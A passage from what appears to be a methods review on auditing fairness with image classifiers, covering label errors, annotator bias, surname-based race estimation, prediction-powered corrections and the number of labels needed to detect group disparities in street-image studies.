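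Label errors matter most when an estimate depends on very few images. The flood estimate depends on three missed floods. Only one researcher labeled those images, and whether a wet street counts as flooded can be a matter of judgment.

### A corrected model that looked less fair

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tests how deliberately introduced label errors affect a comparison between groups. In segmentation, a model outlines an object instead of giving a yes or no answer. The researchers started with 30,000 photographs of faces with existing outlines, which they treated as accurate. They shrank some of the women's outlines but none of the men's, then trained a model on the result.

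The model's score measures how much its outlines overlapped with the reference outlines, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher the score was for men than for women.

| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured with the altered labels | Gap measured with the accurate labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |
| 100% | 2.6 points | 21.0 points |

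As more labels became wrong, the model learned to draw women's outlines too small, so it agreed better with the altered labels. The measured gap fell while the true gap nearly quadrupled.

Parikh and colleagues also trained a corrected model, which learned how the labels differed between groups and then drew every outline in the style of the men's labels. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the correction reduced the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. But the gap measured with the altered labels rose from 11.5 to 12.0, because the model's accurate outlines of women disagreed with the shrunken ones. A researcher who had only the altered labels would have concluded that the correction had failed.

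They also tested a way to look for label errors without accurate labels. A researcher trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict labels for the rest, and counts its confident predictions that differ from the existing labels. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the estimated error rate was 15.0% for women and about 3% for men. The signal weakened when all of the women's outlines were shrunk, because the model had learned the error. Comparing the model's predictions with accurate labels instead gave rates of 18.4% and 2.2%. Confident predictions that differ from the labels can help a researcher choose images to relabel, but their absence doesn't establish that the labels are accurate.

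### Why annotators make mistakes

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical framework that divides labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and temporary lapses. The table shows how the framework applies to street photographs.

| Source of error | Example | When it differs by group | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
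| Difficulty of the image | A police car is half hidden in the dark | One group's images are harder to judge | Clearer instructions and more information about the scene |
| Annotator's tendency | An annotator labels only cars with visible markings | Different annotators label different groups | Having every annotator label images from every group |
| Temporary lapse | A tired annotator overlooks a car | One group's images come at the end of long sessions | Random order, shorter sessions and repeated labels |

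Chew and colleagues tested the framework on text, using four annotators' judgments of whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs. The odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs, but some link was likely because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotators' own judgments. Annotators also differed consistently in how they judged the pairs. Judging whether a photograph shows a police car is more objective than judging what a sentence means, so the relative contributions of ambiguity and annotator differences may not be the same for photographs.

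Collecting several labels per image reduces errors from random lapses, but not errors from difficulties that all annotators share. If three annotators each overlook 20% of police cars independently, a majority vote misses about 10%, but if they all overlook the same 20%, it still misses 20%.

### Relabeling and agreement by group

A researcher can estimate how often the labels are wrong by having a new annotator relabel a random subset of each group's images, including images labeled negative. The annotator should not see the first label, the classifier's output or the neighborhood, because any of these could influence the answer. Brightening the image, or checking the frames just before and after it, may reveal a car that isn't visible in the original.

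Researchers should also report annotator agreement separately for each group. Overall agreement is uninformative for rare objects, as this example with 1,000 images per group shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators found a police car | 18 | 12 |
| Only one annotator found a police car | 2 | 8 |
| Neither found a police car | 980 | 980 |
| Agreement on all images | 99.8% | 99.2% |
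| Agreement on images where at least one found a police car | 90% | 60% |

The counts also give a rough estimate of how many cars both annotators missed. Suppose each annotator found 16 cars in group B, including 12 that they both found. Each therefore found 75% of the other's cars. If each also found 75% of all the cars, the total is 16/0.75, or about 21, which is one more than the 20 they found between them. The true number is probably higher, because cars hard for one annotator to see are usually hard for the other too.

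### Groups of areas and groups of people

Even with perfect labels, a calibration check may compare different groups from those in the results. Franchi and colleagues compared areas with above-median shares of Black residents against the rest, but reported results for Black and white residents of the whole city. Equal calibration across the two sets of areas doesn't guarantee equal calibration across the two groups of people.

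Suppose a city has three kinds of areas, everyone in it is either Black or white, and police cars are equally common everywhere.

| Kind of area | Share of the city's residents | Black share | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Black | 25% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Mixed | 25% | 30% | 0.90 |
| Mostly white | 50% | 5% | 0.80 |

If the check uses equal numbers of images from the mostly Black and mixed areas, average recall is 0.80 both in the half of the city with more Black residents and in the other half, so the check passes. But most Black residents live where recall is 0.70. Weighted by where people live, recall is 0.75 for Black residents and 0.82 for white residents. Even with no false alarms, white residents would appear to see 9% more police cars than Black residents if both groups actually saw the same number.

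A researcher can avoid this problem by giving each labeled image the same weight in the check that it has in a racial group's final estimate. The researcher then compares the corrected estimate with the labels for each group. Uneven weights make the check less precise, so the researcher needs more labels.

Results based on areas can also hide differences between people in the same area. Franchi and colleagues assume that all of an area's residents are equally likely to see a police car. Suppose an area's Black residents live on an avenue where 3% of images show a police car, while its white residents live on side streets where 1% do. If the avenue and the side streets have equal numbers of images, the researchers would estimate 2% for both groups, even with a perfect classifier. They used small census areas to make their assumption more plausible, but acknowledge that differences within areas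 may remain.

### Groups predicted from faces

When photographs show people, researchers sometimes use a second classifier to predict each person's gender, age or skin type. Its mistakes put some people in the wrong group.

Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, developed tests for face datasets that allow for errors in predicted gender and skin type. Their skin-type classifier was right for 76% of computer-generated faces and at most 65% of celebrity photographs. To compare the skin types of men and women, they randomly switched some of the predicted genders, based on how often those predictions were wrong, and replaced some of the predicted skin types with manual labels. They repeated this many times and used the median p-value.

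The adjustments changed 88 of 126 results, and 84 of those changes made the audit more tolerant. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to accept equality too readily, but they wanted to avoid discouraging users with too many false rejections.

Mistakes in group membership usually shrink the difference between groups, so randomly swapping people between the groups can move the estimate further from the truth. Suppose 40% of women and 20% of men have a certain skin type, and 10% of the people in each predicted gender group are misclassified. If these mistakes are unrelated to skin type, the predicted groups have shares of 38% and 22%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 16. Swapping another 10% at random reduces it to 12.8. A non-significant difference after random swapping is therefore weak evidence of equality.

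### Groups predicted from names

When researchers have names instead of faces, they often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each race from the racial makeup of their neighborhood and of people who share their surname. Many researchers then assign each person to the most likely race, which has the same problem as classify and count. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of being white and a 40% chance of being Black, these researchers would count 100 white people and no Black people.

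Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *lBISG*, used Florida's voter file, which records the race that voters report, to measure the effect of assigning each voter to the most likely race. This overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. Adding up the probabilities instead understated the white share by only 1.4 points and the Black share by only 0.8 points.

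They also prove that assigning people to the likeliest group shrinks a disparity between two groups in the same place, even if the probabilities are exactly right:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − share of people assigned to A who belong to B − share of people assigned to B who belong to A)

The proof assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, the outcome doesn't depend on the name. For example, suppose 30% of Black residents and 10% of white residents in an area have a surveillance camera outside their home. The area has two equally common surnames. People with the first are 90% Black, and people with the second are 30% Black. Under the assumption, 28% of people with the first surname and 16% of people with the second have a camera.

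| Method | Black residents | White residents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Assign everyone to the likeliest race | 28% | 16% | 12 points |
| Weight each person by the probabilities | 25% | 17.5% | 7.5 points |
| Solve for the two rates | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

Simple weighting does worst here because it assumes that race makes no difference among people with the same name and location. The last method instead assumes that the name makes no difference among people of the same race and location. If b and w are the rates for Black and white residents, this gives two equations:

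0.9b + 0.1w = 0.28

0.3b + 0.7w = 0.16

Solving them requires the original, unrounded probabilities. Chasalow and colleagues use BIRDiE, a more general method based on the same assumption. The assumption can fail if, for example, surnames also distinguish subgroups that live on different streets.

The probabilities of group membership also have to be calibrated. Chasalow and colleagues asked a language model for a list of typical Asian surnames, which included "Lee". A model trained to recognize names on that list gave similar names high scores for being Asian, although most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. They therefore combined such scores with data on where each group lives to estimate usable probabilities.

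Rounding each image's group probabilities to a single group can make a classifier look better calibrated across groups than it is. Suppose 10% of the flagged images assigned to group A belong to group B, and 30% of those assigned to group B belong to group A. If precision depends only on the true group, a 10-point gap in precision would appear to be only 6 points.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn checks whether its AI ranking systems treat racial groups equally. The company weights members' results by their BISG probabilities and never assigns anyone a single race. The researchers list bias in the resulting estimates as a known limitation of BISG. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race in a voluntary survey, but respondents may differ from other members. When the researchers tried to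 adjust for this, they got the direction of the bias right but had difficulty estimating its size.

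## What to do when the groups differ, or when the check cannot tell

If a classifier's predictive values differ between groups, correcting every group with the same pooled values biases the estimated disparity. If the check is too small to detect a difference, the researcher doesn't know how large the bias might be. The same remedies are available in both cases, ranging from methods that need few labels but assume a lot about the classifier to methods that need many labels but assume nothing about it.

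### Recalibrating with the variable that causes the trouble

Sometimes the researcher knows why the predictive values differ. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of images in each group, both by day and at night, and its precision is always 0.80. It misses a police car in 0.2% of unflagged daytime images and 0.8% of unflagged nighttime images. If 20% of group A's images and 50% of group B's were taken at night, the true prevalences are 1.12% and 1.30%, a ratio of 1.16. A pooled false omission rate gives 1.21% for both groups and hides the disparity. Using separate false omission rates for day and night gives the correct ratio.

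For a continuous variable, such as distance from a police station, the researcher can fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the classifier's score and the distance. Averaging the fitted probabilities over all of a group's images then gives the label's prevalence in that group. Wu and Resnick list alternatives to binning for drawing the calibration curve. Isotonic regression requires only that the share of positives rise with the score, and Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve. A smooth curve needs fewer labels but is wrong if the true curve has another shape.

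Recalibration works only if the group makes no further difference once the variable is known. In the example, night images with the same output must be equally likely to belong to the class in both groups. The researcher can test this by adding the group to the regression, though with a small sample the test may again miss a difference. Recalibration also can't account for a cause that nobody recorded, such as a dirty lens.

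### Separate predictive values for each group

When precision or the false omission rate may differ between groups, the researcher can estimate both separately in each group and use those values in the predictive-value correction. This requires a random labeled sample from every group. Precision may vary between streets within a group, because a random sample includes those streets in the right proportions. However, the estimates are valid only for the group as a whole and may be wrong for a single neighborhood within it.

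### Correcting each group by its own errors

Another method corrects the flagged rate directly. For each labeled image, the researcher subtracts the classifier's output from the truth, with 1 meaning that the object is present and 0 that it is absent. A missed object counts as +1, a false alarm as −1, and a correct answer as 0. Then:

corrected rate = flagged rate + average of (truth − output) in the group's labeled sample

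The proof that this is unbiased takes two lines:

expected average of (truth − output) = prevalence − flagged rate

expected corrected rate = flagged rate + (prevalence − flagged rate) = prevalence

The first line holds because the average in a random sample equals, in expectation, the average in the whole group. The proof requires correct labels and a classifier that was not trained or tuned on the sample, but it would hold even if the classifier flagged images at random.

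In the first section's example, police cars appeared in 2% of images in both groups, but the classifier flagged 1.796% of group A's images and 1.396% of group B's. Per 100,000 images, it missed 400 cars in group A and 800 in group B, and raised 196 false alarms in each. Correcting each group for its own errors therefore adds 0.204 percentage points to group A's rate and 0.604 to group B's. Both corrected rates are 2% on average, whereas the pooled corrections left a false disparity.

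The variance depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If m is the share of all the group's images that contain a missed object, a is the share that are false alarms, and n is the number of labeled images, then:

variance = [m + a − (m − a)²] / n

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach into a general framework that also covers medians and regression coefficients. The paper notes that the version for averages is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. The paper's variance formula has a second term for the limited number of unlabeled images, which is negligible when there are millions of them.

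The correction can be less precise than using the labels alone. For a rare object, the variance from labels alone is about (m + h)/n, where h is the share of images that the classifier flags correctly. The corrected rate is therefore more precise only when correct flags outnumber false alarms, so the classifier's precision must be above about 0.5. For the flood study's San Francisco storm, where the classifier's precision was 0.143, this correction would have made the estimate worse.

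*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the classifier's output an adjustable weight. A weight of 0 uses only the labels, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) gives a formula for the weight that minimizes the variance. For yes/no outputs and a very large collection, the formula reduces to precision minus the false omission rate. With that weight, the result equals the predictive-value correction with the group's own values, so a researcher who uses separate predictive values is already using the tuned method.

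### Regressions and imperfect labels

Design-based supervised learning extends the correction to samples in which some images had a higher chance of selection. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes it as closely related to prediction-powered inference. Each labeled image gets a corrected value:

corrected value = output + (truth − output) / chance of selection

Unlabeled images keep the classifier's output. If the classifier did not flag an image that had a 1 in 20 chance of being selected for labeling, and annotators find a police car in it, its corrected value is 20. The researcher can then use the corrected values in a regression, for example to compare neighborhoods while adjusting for land use.

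*Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis* (Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to photographs of protests, Twitter images about the Black Lives Matter movement, and American news coverage of migrant caravans. It found that ignoring even the small errors of very accurate systems can cause substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals.

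These methods treat the labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a version for studies in which experts review only some of the labels. It uses the reviewed labels to correct the others, then uses the result to correct the classifier. In tests on artificial and partly artificial data, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the reviewed labels, when the unreviewed labels contained useful information. The method can't correct a label for a police car that is too dark for the experts to see.

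### What the group-specific correction costs

The next table is a calculation based on the police-car study's counts, not a published result. It assumes two separate groups with 10,000 labeled images each and a prevalence of about 1.2%. Based on the counts and a precision of 0.80, the classifier misses a police car in 0.45% of all images and raises a false alarm in 0.19%. The last column shows how many labeled images are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 14% gap.

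| Method | Standard error of each group's prevalence | Standard error of the ratio | Labels per group to detect a 14% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 9% | 13% | 75,000 |
| Group-specific correction | 7% | 9% | 40,000 |
| The same, after people check every flagged image | 6% | 8% | 28,000 |

The standard error for the second row is √(0.0064/10,000), or 0.08 percentage points, about 7% of the prevalence. If the measured ratio were 1.14, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.95 to 1.37, which includes 1, so the gap would not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

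The 14% gap in the police-car study is between Black and white residents, many of whom live in the same areas. Errors on images that count toward both groups partly cancel, so the uncertainty in that comparison could be smaller.

With pooled values, errors in the labeled sample affect both groups in the same way and hardly change the ratio. Without assuming that the values are equal across groups, reducing the standard error of the ratio to 1% would take nearly 900,000 labeled images per group. The assumption avoids most of that labeling, but if it is wrong, the estimate is biased by an unknown amount.

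Other assumptions can reduce the number of labels needed. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations*, notes that existing corrections tend to have large standard errors. The method assumes that the group affects the label only through the content of the image. This is true by design if annotators see only the photograph, but may fail if they also know which neighborhood it came from.

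### Testing first and pooling afterwards

Many researchers test whether the classifier performs equally well in each group, then pool the groups if they find no significant difference. They usually calculate the published confidence interval as if they knew performance was equal, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Suppose unequal errors distort the pooled ratio by 9%, about one standard error of the group-specific estimate in the table. A test based on the difference between the pooled and group-specific estimates would miss this distortion 83% of the time. The researcher would then publish the pooled ratio with an error bar of perhaps 2%, which excludes the true value. In the other 17% of cases, the researcher would use the group-specific estimate. But the test is most likely to be significant when that estimate happens to fall far from the pooled one, so its interval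 sometimes misses the true value too. Overall, the published "95%" interval would contain the true ratio only about 14% of the time.

A slightly biased pooled estimate can be closer to the truth than a noisy group-specific one. If unequal errors distort the ratio by 5%, the pooled estimate is off by about 5%, while the group-specific estimate is typically off by 9%. The bigger problem is then that the pooled estimate's interval doesn't include the bias. A researcher could keep the pooled estimate and widen its interval by the largest distortion that an equivalence test has not ruled out. But ruling out a distortion above 5% would take nearly 100,000 labeled images per group, even if the measured difference were zero.

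A cheaper option is to choose the method before looking at the labels and publish both estimates, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the assumption.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between using the same values for every group and estimating each group's values independently. A group with many labels gets values close to its independent estimates, and the fewer labels a group has, the more its values depend on data from the other groups.

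Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, use a Bayesian model that gives each group its own calibration curve:

log-odds of the object = c + a × log(score) − b × log(1 − score)

The model assumes that the groups' values of a, b and c come from a shared distribution, which it estimates from the labeled data. It then uses each group's curve to convert the scores of unlabeled items into probabilities.

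Ji and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of labels needed to compare groups. In one of their examples, recall is 95% in one group and 90% in another, the smaller group makes up 20% of the data, and 20% of each group is positive. Estimating the gap in recall to within one percentage point, with 95% probability, takes at least 96,000 labels without such a model.

However, the model can give a narrow interval around a wrong estimate if the true calibration curves don't have the shape it assumes. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, tested it on artificial data with 400 labeled and 20,000 unlabeled cases. It was the most precise of the methods compared when the scores behaved the same way in both groups. When they behaved differently, it substantially underestimated the gap in recall, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about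 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, that share fell below 40%, because the intervals became narrower without moving closer to the true gap.

Partial pooling can also apply to prevalence instead of the classifier's errors. The flood model by Franchi and colleagues does this for neighboring census tracts. When they fitted it to 30% of the images, its estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with each tract's flagged rate in the remaining images, compared with 0.39 for the flagged rate in the first 30%. But this test compares the estimates with the classifier's own output, so a tract's estimate could match well even if the classifier misses most floods there. The model also fully pools the error rates, so smoothing prevalence doesn't protect against unequal recall.

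With many groups, researchers can combine partial pooling with the group-specific correction. Li and Ignatiadis first apply the tuned correction to each group's estimate, then move the estimate toward the classifier's uncorrected average, moving noisier estimates further. They tested this on photographs from Galaxy Zoo 2, estimating the share of spiral galaxies in 122 subgroups. Each estimate used labels for 20% of the images.

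| Estimate | Mean squared error, in thousandths | Subgroups where it was closer to the truth than labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.07 | |
| Classifier alone | 7.20 | 17% |
| Plain correction | 1.15 | 59% |
| Tuned correction | 1.03 | 68% |
| Tuned correction with partial pooling | 0.89 | 67% |

The classifier alone did worst, even though it had every image. The corrections removed most of its error. Partial pooling then reduced the average error slightly more, but it did not help a larger share of subgroups.

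This approach is better suited to mapping many neighborhoods than to testing whether two groups differ. It moves the estimates toward the classifier's uncorrected averages, which brings back part of the bias that the correction removed. Li and Ignatiadis also leave confidence intervals for future work.

### Adding unlabeled images

Unlabeled images can also make the calibration check more precise. In each group, Gao and Gronsbell fit a flexible regression that predicts the label from the score and other recorded characteristics. They use it to fill in the missing labels, then calculate recall and other measures from the filled-in data. The regression includes the classifier's yes/no output, which makes the predicted labels correct on average among both flagged and unflagged cases. The estimates therefore approach the true values as the number of labels grows, even if the regression has the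 wrong form.

They tried this on a model that detects depression from hospital records, with 872 labeled and 28,766 unlabeled patients. The method reduced the variance of the estimated racial gaps in recall and false positive rate by at least 43.5%, so the same precision would require at least 43.5% fewer labels. Neither gap was statistically significant. In a street-image study, the recorded characteristics might include the time of day, the weather and the distance from a police station.

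In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combine the scores of several classifiers that do the same task. They use labeled and unlabeled data together to estimate how the scores are distributed among positive cases and among negative ones. They then calculate the chance that each unlabeled case is positive, draw possible labels from these chances, and measure each classifier against those labels.

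They tested the method on predictions of critical outcomes for hospital patients, with 20 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled cases. Compared with using the labels alone, it reduced the error in estimates of subgroup performance by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. The method from Ji and colleagues did almost as well for race and age, but not for sex.

These results don't carry over easily to a calibration check. Shanmugam and colleagues use all patients together to estimate the chance of a positive outcome for each combination of scores, then apply that estimate to each subgroup. This assumes that the relationship is the same in every subgroup, which is what a calibration check is meant to test. Using several classifiers makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but they could all miss the same dark police cars.

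The benefit also shrinks as the number of labels grows. Across the experiments, the method's advantage over labels alone fell from a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels to 1.6 with 100, and a study with thousands of labels would probably gain much less. With only 20 labels, where the advantage was larger, a random sample of street images would usually contain no police car.

### How large an error would erase the finding

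A researcher who can't get enough labels can still report how much the classifier's accuracy would have to differ between groups to explain the measured disparity. If people have removed all the false alarms, as in the camera study, only recall matters. A measured ratio of 1.5 would then reflect no real disparity if recall were 1.5 times as high in the group that appears to see more of the object.

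When false alarms remain, the researcher can use the predictive values. In the police-car study, the gap between Black and white residents is 13% of the city average, or about 0.16 percentage points if the average prevalence is 1.2%. With 0.94% of images flagged, any one of these differences would erase it:

| Difference in the classifier's performance | Size needed to erase the gap |
|---|---|
| Lower precision for Black residents | About 17 points |
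| Higher false omission rate for white residents | About 0.16 points |
| Both together | About 8 points and 0.08 points |

Classifier error is much less likely to explain the difference between Manhattan and Staten Island. If precision is 80% and the false omission rate is 0.45% in Staten Island, precision in Manhattan would have to be only about 9% to erase the difference. Alternatively, the false omission rate in Staten Island would have to be about 1.8%, four times the rate in Manhattan.

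These numbers are more informative alongside the results of the calibration check. The earlier calculation for the police-car study found that differences too small for the check to detect could create a false racial gap of 6% to 8%. So if the measured predictive values were equal in the two halves of the city, a range of roughly 6% to 22% would describe the racial gap better than the narrow published error bars.

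The researcher should also show the results under different assumptions, as Wu and Resnick do for toxic comments. For the police-car study, the two pooled corrections would put the racial difference between 13% and 26% of the city average. But this range assumes that one of two kinds of equality holds, and it would be too narrow if neither does.

### When to check every flagged image, or stop

Having people check every flagged image, as in the camera study, is worthwhile when the object is rare and false alarms are the main problem. Checking all 233,596 images flagged by the police-car classifier would take one person about 320 hours at five seconds each. It would reduce the standard error of the ratio only from 9% to 8% (see the cost table), because most of the uncertainty comes from missed police cars.

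If people will check the flagged images, the researcher can lower the threshold to catch more objects. In the first section's calibration table, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the number of flagged images from 1,796 to 2,396 in group A and from 1,396 to 2,096 in group B. Once people remove the false alarms, the ratio between the groups' counts is 1.18 instead of 1.33. The true ratio is 1, so the researcher still needs a random sample of unflagged images from each group.

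Sometimes the classifier adds so little that the researcher might as well label random images and work without it. In the flood study, the classifier missed about 82% of the flooded images. With the same number of randomly chosen labels, the plain correction would give a standard error only about 4% smaller than using the labels alone.

The researcher should abandon the comparison if confirming the smallest disparity that matters would take more labels than the budget allows, and if plausible differences in the classifier's errors between groups could explain the measured disparity. Based on the figures in the cost table, a researcher who can label only 5,000 images per group has little chance of confirming a 14% gap. The researcher can still publish the wide interval, which may rule out very large disparities.

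More labels won't help if annotators can't see the object in one group's photographs, or if no camera photographed the streets where the object is most common. The researcher then needs another source of data, such as flood sensors, officers' phone locations or counts made in person on the street.
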